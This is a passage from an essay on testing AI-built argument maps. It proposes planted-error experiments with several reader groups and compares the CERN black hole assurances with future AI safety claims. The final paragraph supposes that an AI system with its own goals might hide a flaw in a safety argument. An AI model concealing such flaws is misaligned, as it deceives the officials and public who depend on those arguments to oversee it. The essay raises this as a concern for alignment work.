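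Researchers could adapt the planted-error test to maps by giving one group an AI-built map, a second group an ordinary AI report drawn from the same sources, and a third group only the sources. The questions could come from obscure scientific controversies that later experiments settled, so the answers would be known. The planted errors should include missing objections as well as misstated sources. Paying 500 participants $20 each would cost $10,000, about a twentieth of the prize money, not counting the researchers' own time.

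It would be worth including a fourth group that received an incomplete map. The AI would collect the claims and draw most of the links, but readers would supply some of the unstated assumptions. This might preserve part of the exercise that helped students in Melbourne and Princeton, much as hints preserved the Turkish students' practice. A few weeks later, everyone would analyse a new article without AI. If the fourth group did best, builders would have a reason to leave some of the work to readers, even though a judge comparing finished products might mark them down for it.

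Most of what FLF asked for is civic technology. A health agency or a newspaper might pay for a reliable map of the research on eggs, whatever its views on the dangers of AI. Lewis's entry runs on existing models, so it is hardly capabilities work.

The black hole case is arguably the best practice for alignment. A small group of specialists assured the public that their experiment would not destroy the world, and hardly anyone outside physics could check their reasons. AI companies may ask governments to accept similar assurances about their next systems, and AI may write much of the supporting argument. Officials would need to know which claims the assurance depends on and whether an important objection is missing. An AI system with goals of its own might also have a reason to hide a flaw in the argument, whereas the physicists at CERN had none, because they would have died too if they were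 wrong.
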